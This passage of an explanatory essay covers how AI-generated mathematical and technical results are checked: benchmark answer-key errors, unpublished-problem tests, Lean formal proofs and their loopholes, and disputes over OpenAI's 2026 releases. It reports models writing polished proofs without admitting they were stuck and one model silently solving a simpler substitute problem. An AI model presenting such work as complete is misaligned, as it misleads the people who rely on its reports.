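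People also have to decide what a program should do, because tests can't determine that. If nobody considered what happens when a user enters 29 February, the tests probably won't cover it.

### Measurement and experiment

Some answers predict something that people can measure. If a model calculates that a shelf will sag by 4 millimetres under a load of 20 kilograms, someone can load the shelf and measure the sag. The result doesn't depend on how convincing the calculation looked. But a correct prediction for one shelf is only limited evidence for a longer one, because the sag changes with the conditions. A faulty calculation can also give the right number by luck.

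Measurement is slow when the prediction concerns the distant future or rare events. Directly testing a prediction that a part will last ten years takes ten years. Engineers can speed this up with heat or heavier loads, but then they must assume that parts wear out the same way under those conditions. To be 95% confident that fewer than one part in 1,000 is defective, they must test about 3,000 parts and find no defects, because with a defect rate of one in 1,000, all 3,000 parts would still pass about 5% of the time (0.999^3,000 ≈ 0.05).

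Someone also has to judge whether the instrument works. In 2011 physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that subatomic particles called neutrinos had travelled about 730 kilometres some 60 nanoseconds faster than light would. They searched for a fault because the result contradicted relativity, and later traced it mainly to a badly connected fibre-optic cable. If the same fault had produced the expected speed, it might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

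Many technical claims make no testable prediction. For example, one result that OpenAI released in October 2026 concerns multiplying two square tables of numbers. Doubling the width of the tables takes about eight times as much work with the method taught in schools, but only about 4.8 times as much with the claimed method. That figure describes how the work grows as the tables become extremely large, and according to a summary in thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, nobody has found a case in which the method is faster in practice. Confirming the claim therefore requires a proof, since timing the method on a computer can't confirm it.

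A theory can also match experiments without a proof that its mathematics is sound. Physicists rely on Yang–Mills theory, which describes the forces between subatomic particles, because its predictions match their measurements. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, many physicists think it matters little whether the theory has a sound mathematical foundation, but mathematicians want a proof.

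### Answer keys and the models that contradict them

FrontierMath is a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Its answers are numbers or other exact expressions, so a program can compare them with a key. Epoch released a corrected version in June 2026 and reported in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that 42% of the problems had errors, even though experts had written them specifically to test the strongest models. Some of these errors may have made a question unclear without making the key wrong.

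The answer key to Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions by experts in many subjects, also seems to contain errors. *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), by FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, reports that published research directly contradicted about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers. One question asks for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the key gives oganesson. Scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, each lasting less than a second, and they expect that it would be a solid rather than a gas.

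The organisers probably made this worse by keeping a question only if leading models failed to give the answer in the key. Suppose experts submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with a wrong key, and the models correctly answer 90% of the other 950. The organisers then keep 95 questions with a correct key and all 50 with a wrong one, which raises the share of wrong keys from 5% to about a third.

Comparing the answer key with a strong model's answers could have exposed the faulty key for the triangle, and this check becomes more useful as models improve. Suppose another set of 1,000 questions has 50 wrong keys, and the model never makes the same mistake as the key. A model that answers 80% of the questions correctly disagrees with 190 correct keys and all 50 wrong ones, so about one in five of its disagreements involves a wrong key. A model that answers 98% correctly disagrees with only 19 correct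 keys and the same 50 wrong ones, so nearly three quarters of its 69 disagreements involve wrong keys. An expert who checks those 69 finds every wrong key without rereading the other 931 questions.

But this can become circular. If the organisers replace the key with the stronger model's answer in all 69 cases, that model will score 100%, although it is wrong on about 20 questions. Another model that answers the 19 questions correctly will lose points. Any mistakes that the stronger model shares with the key will also remain. The corrected key then favours the stronger model and any others that share its mistakes.

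An expert can avoid part of this problem by judging both answers without knowing which came from the key. Checking a random sample of the questions on which the model and the key agree would show how many errors they share. FutureHouse used an AI agent to find relevant research, but compared the answers with published findings rather than with the agent's opinion. Published findings are a better standard, although the agent may have overlooked or misread some papers.

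### Questions whose author has an unpublished proof

Models may have seen published questions and answers in training, so some researchers use questions that they have solved but not yet published. For First Proof, 11 mathematicians released ten such problems, drawn from their own research, on 5 February 2026. Scientific American's *AI just got its toughest math test yet. The results are mixed* reports that everyone from OpenAI to amateurs had a week to solve them with AI. According to OpenAI, at least a couple had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them.

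*Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) summarises the organisers' tests of publicly available models, including GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think. The models failed on nearly every problem, but they produced long, well-presented proofs without indicating that they were stuck. OpenAI's unreleased model did better, and the company thought at least five of its ten attempts were probably correct.

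An author who has solved a problem knows the answer and where the difficulty is. The mathematician Martin Hairer asked whether two probability distributions are equivalent, which means that they assign probability zero to the same events. They are not equivalent, but a model concluded that they were because it started from a false claim, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory". Its later steps followed from that claim. A grader who checked only those steps might have passed the proof, but anyone with Hairer's answer could reject it at once.

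Knowing the answer doesn't help much in checking a proof whose conclusion is right. Mohammed Abouzaid's problem was about smoothing a surface with corners. The model showed that the surface could be smoothed near each corner but never checked that the smoothed pieces fit together. Abouzaid had to notice the missing step, and he warned that such a proof looks complete. In another problem, the model replaced the objects in the question with simpler ones, without saying so, and solved that version instead.

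First Proof gives graders a trustworthy answer but still relies on their judgment of the proof. That judgment can be wrong. OpenAI believed one of its incorrect attempts was correct until the organisers published their comments and other mathematicians examined it.

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee also tried an easier check on eight proofs that Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for three of the problems. A program looked up the 22 works the proofs cited and found matches for 16, and the researchers couldn't confirm that any of the other six were invented. But all eight proofs were wrong or incomplete, and each relied on at least one important claim without justifying it. One made the same false claim that Hairer had found in another model's work. Looking up citations doesn't depend on a grader's opinion, but it can't find an error in a claim that has no citation.

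Unpublished problems are also hard to replace. Once the proofs are public, later models can learn them, so the next test needs new unpublished results. Ten problems are too few to measure a model's accuracy with any precision.

### Formal proof

A formal proof is written in a language so exact that a computer can check every step. OpenAI uses one called Lean. Lean's kernel, a small program, accepts a step only if it follows by fixed rules from the axioms or from something the kernel has already accepted. In the faulty proof about n³ − n, Lean would reject the step from "divisible by 4 and by 6" to "divisible by 24", because no rule allows it.

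A proof assistant's kernel checks a proof the same way whether a person wrote it or a model produced it by trial and error. This makes the kernel a much stronger check than an LLM grader, which may share the mistakes of the model it grades. People still have to trust the kernel, but they can inspect one small program far more thoroughly than thousands of long proofs.

A proof can pass Lean's check without being complete if it uses certain shortcuts. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, by the company noze, describes two. A writer can put the word "sorry" in place of a missing proof, and Lean will let later results build on it. Another command hands part of the checking to the compiler, a much larger program that people then have to trust as well. Both are easy to search for, and noze found neither in the main files of ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026.

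A wrong translation is harder to find. The kernel confirms that a proof establishes the statement written in Lean, and a person has to confirm that this statement means what the author intended. Take Goldbach's conjecture, which dates from 1742 and says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. A correct translation is

$$\text{for every even } n>2 \text{ there are } p \text{ and } q \text{ such that } p, q \text{ are prime \textbf{and} } p+q=n$$

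Now suppose that someone writes "if … then" instead of "and":

$$\text{for every even } n>2 \text{ there are } p \text{ and } q \text{ such that \textbf{if} } p, q \text{ are prime \textbf{then} } p+q=n$$

In logic, an "if … then" statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. We can choose p = q = 4 for every n. Four isn't prime, so the statement holds, and Lean will accept a proof of a line or two. The proof is valid but has nothing to do with Goldbach's conjecture.

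A translation can also contain an error that a reader who doesn't know Lean's definitions would miss. For natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), subtraction in Lean stops at zero, so 3 − 5 equals 0. If someone uses natural numbers to state that an account never goes below zero after a payment, Lean will accept a proof that this holds for any balance and any payment, even if the payment is larger than the balance.

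Checking a statement usually takes far less work than checking a proof. Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems takes advantage of this by carefully reviewing new problems and then checking every submitted solution automatically. The risk of a wrong statement is greater when a model writes both the statement and the proof. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that the model that found the ten August results also translated each argument into Lean. People still have to read the model's statements, even though the kernel makes it unnecessary to trust its proofs.

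Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new or important, or whether a correct proof credits the people whose ideas it uses. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports complaints about the academic standards of the same ten results.

### When the paper and the code differ

In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe moving fluids. Mint reports that OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to find the solution and another 17 to formalise and verify it. OpenAI published a paper in ordinary mathematical language and a Lean proof, which it described as a formalisation of the paper's results.

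In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge compared a paper with the Lean code it cites. They found that Lemma 8.6 in the paper states a stronger estimate than the code does. The computer had checked the weaker estimate, so this check does not guarantee that the paper's argument is correct.

The theorem itself may still hold. Hansen told the Hindustan Times that he thinks the Lean code solves the Navier–Stokes problem, but by a different argument from the paper's. OpenAI replied that its models may have found two distinct proofs. If the final statement in Lean translates the theorem faithfully, anyone who needs only the theorem can rely on it. But a mathematician who borrows Lemma 8.6 from the paper would be relying on an estimate that no computer has checked.

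Hansen's team also asked ChatGPT about the lemma, and its answer supported their concern, but this adds little because it is one more grader's opinion. A better argument is that anyone who reads Lean can compare the two estimates directly.

A later case shows that people can disagree even about a statement that has a Lean proof. On 26 October OpenAI announced that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory "exists" in the mathematical sense. It had finished the Lean formalisation ten days earlier, but gave the 1,147-page manuscript only to a committee of five physicists. In *Secret Unified Physics Slop* (2026), the mathematical physicist Peter Woit complained that the announcement didn't specify what "existence" meant. Without the exact statement, outsiders couldn't tell what Lean had checked.

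The committee released the material about a month later. According to Woit's *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, its reviews mainly checked whether the Lean code agreed with the written claims. Woit rejects the claim, made by some, that the result solves half of the prize problem on Yang–Mills theory. He also objects to OpenAI's description of a related result as a "unified completion of the Standard Model", because the physical model it uses has no Higgs field, an essential part of the Standard Model. Woit is a harsh critic and had only looked quickly at some of the material, so his judgment isn't final. But running Lean again can't settle his objection, because it is about what the theorems mean.

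### The 722 manuscripts

OpenAI's release of 6 October 2026 used these checks on a far larger scale. Its 722 manuscripts form 372 families of related results, and Techno-Science reports that they came from about 4,000 problems OpenAI gave the model. Of the main results, 42% have Lean proofs, so if each family has one main result, roughly 216 do not.

The three manuscripts that OpenAI withdrew within a day over a sign error all came from the group without Lean proofs, according to thezvi. Lean would almost certainly have caught the error, because the next step doesn't follow from an argument with a wrong sign. It would also have stopped the two dependent manuscripts, which used a construction the error invalidated, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains.

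Formal checking might not have caught all the problems in the 14 manuscripts that OpenAI revised. Retraction Watch reports that the revisions included repairs to proofs, corrected statements and clearer hypotheses. If a theorem omits a condition that it needs, Lean will reject any proof of it. But Lean may accept a proof of a theorem that includes an unnecessary condition or differs slightly from what its author meant.

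Accounts differ on who found the errors. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports that OpenAI discovered them in an internal audit, while Infobae credits outside experts. The difference matters because if OpenAI found a fatal error in a day, it could probably have found it before the release. Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, said OpenAI should have first announced the results that had Lean proofs, and he expects people to find more errors in the rest.

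The withdrawals and revisions affected 17 manuscripts, or 2.4% of the total. That figure counts only manuscripts with problems found by then, and few people had read the manuscripts closely. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and an expert on Lean, looked at 30 in his field. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), he considered only seven relevant, and only one of those had a Lean proof. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* notes that experts usually need months or years to accept a major result.

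As of late November, Infobae still reported three withdrawals. Opinions of the writing varied. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University dismissed some texts as AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that the ones he read cited other mathematicians better. Neither comment is about correctness, although an unreadable proof is harder to check.

Thezvi argues that the model's own checking must be quite good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would otherwise have found many more by now. This argument gets stronger as more people read the manuscripts. It was weak in the first days, when thezvi made it, and it remains weak for any manuscript that experts can't follow or haven't opened. An LLM grader's opinion is even weaker evidence. Information Age reports that when a mathematician asked GPT-5.6 Sol about one of the best-known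 results, its response called the result "a serious hallucination". The proof may be wrong, or the grader may have rejected it only because such a breakthrough seemed implausible.

The number of faulty results in the release also depends on how many of the model's attempts failed. If the model wrote faulty proofs for 2,000 of the 4,000 problems and OpenAI's checks caught 99% of them, the release would still contain 20 faulty results, or about one family in 19. Andrew Sutherland of MIT has asked OpenAI to publish the problems that its model failed to solve, arguing that open science requires it. That list, with the failed proofs, would also help others estimate how well the company's checks work.

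A random audit would give a more direct answer. If experts randomly chose 60 of the manuscripts without Lean proofs, read them thoroughly and found fatal errors in three, the best estimate of the error rate would be 5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to 14%. At a week per manuscript, the audit would take one expert more than a year. Translating the main results into Lean would take less expert time, since a model can write the proofs and the experts need to read only the statements and definitions.
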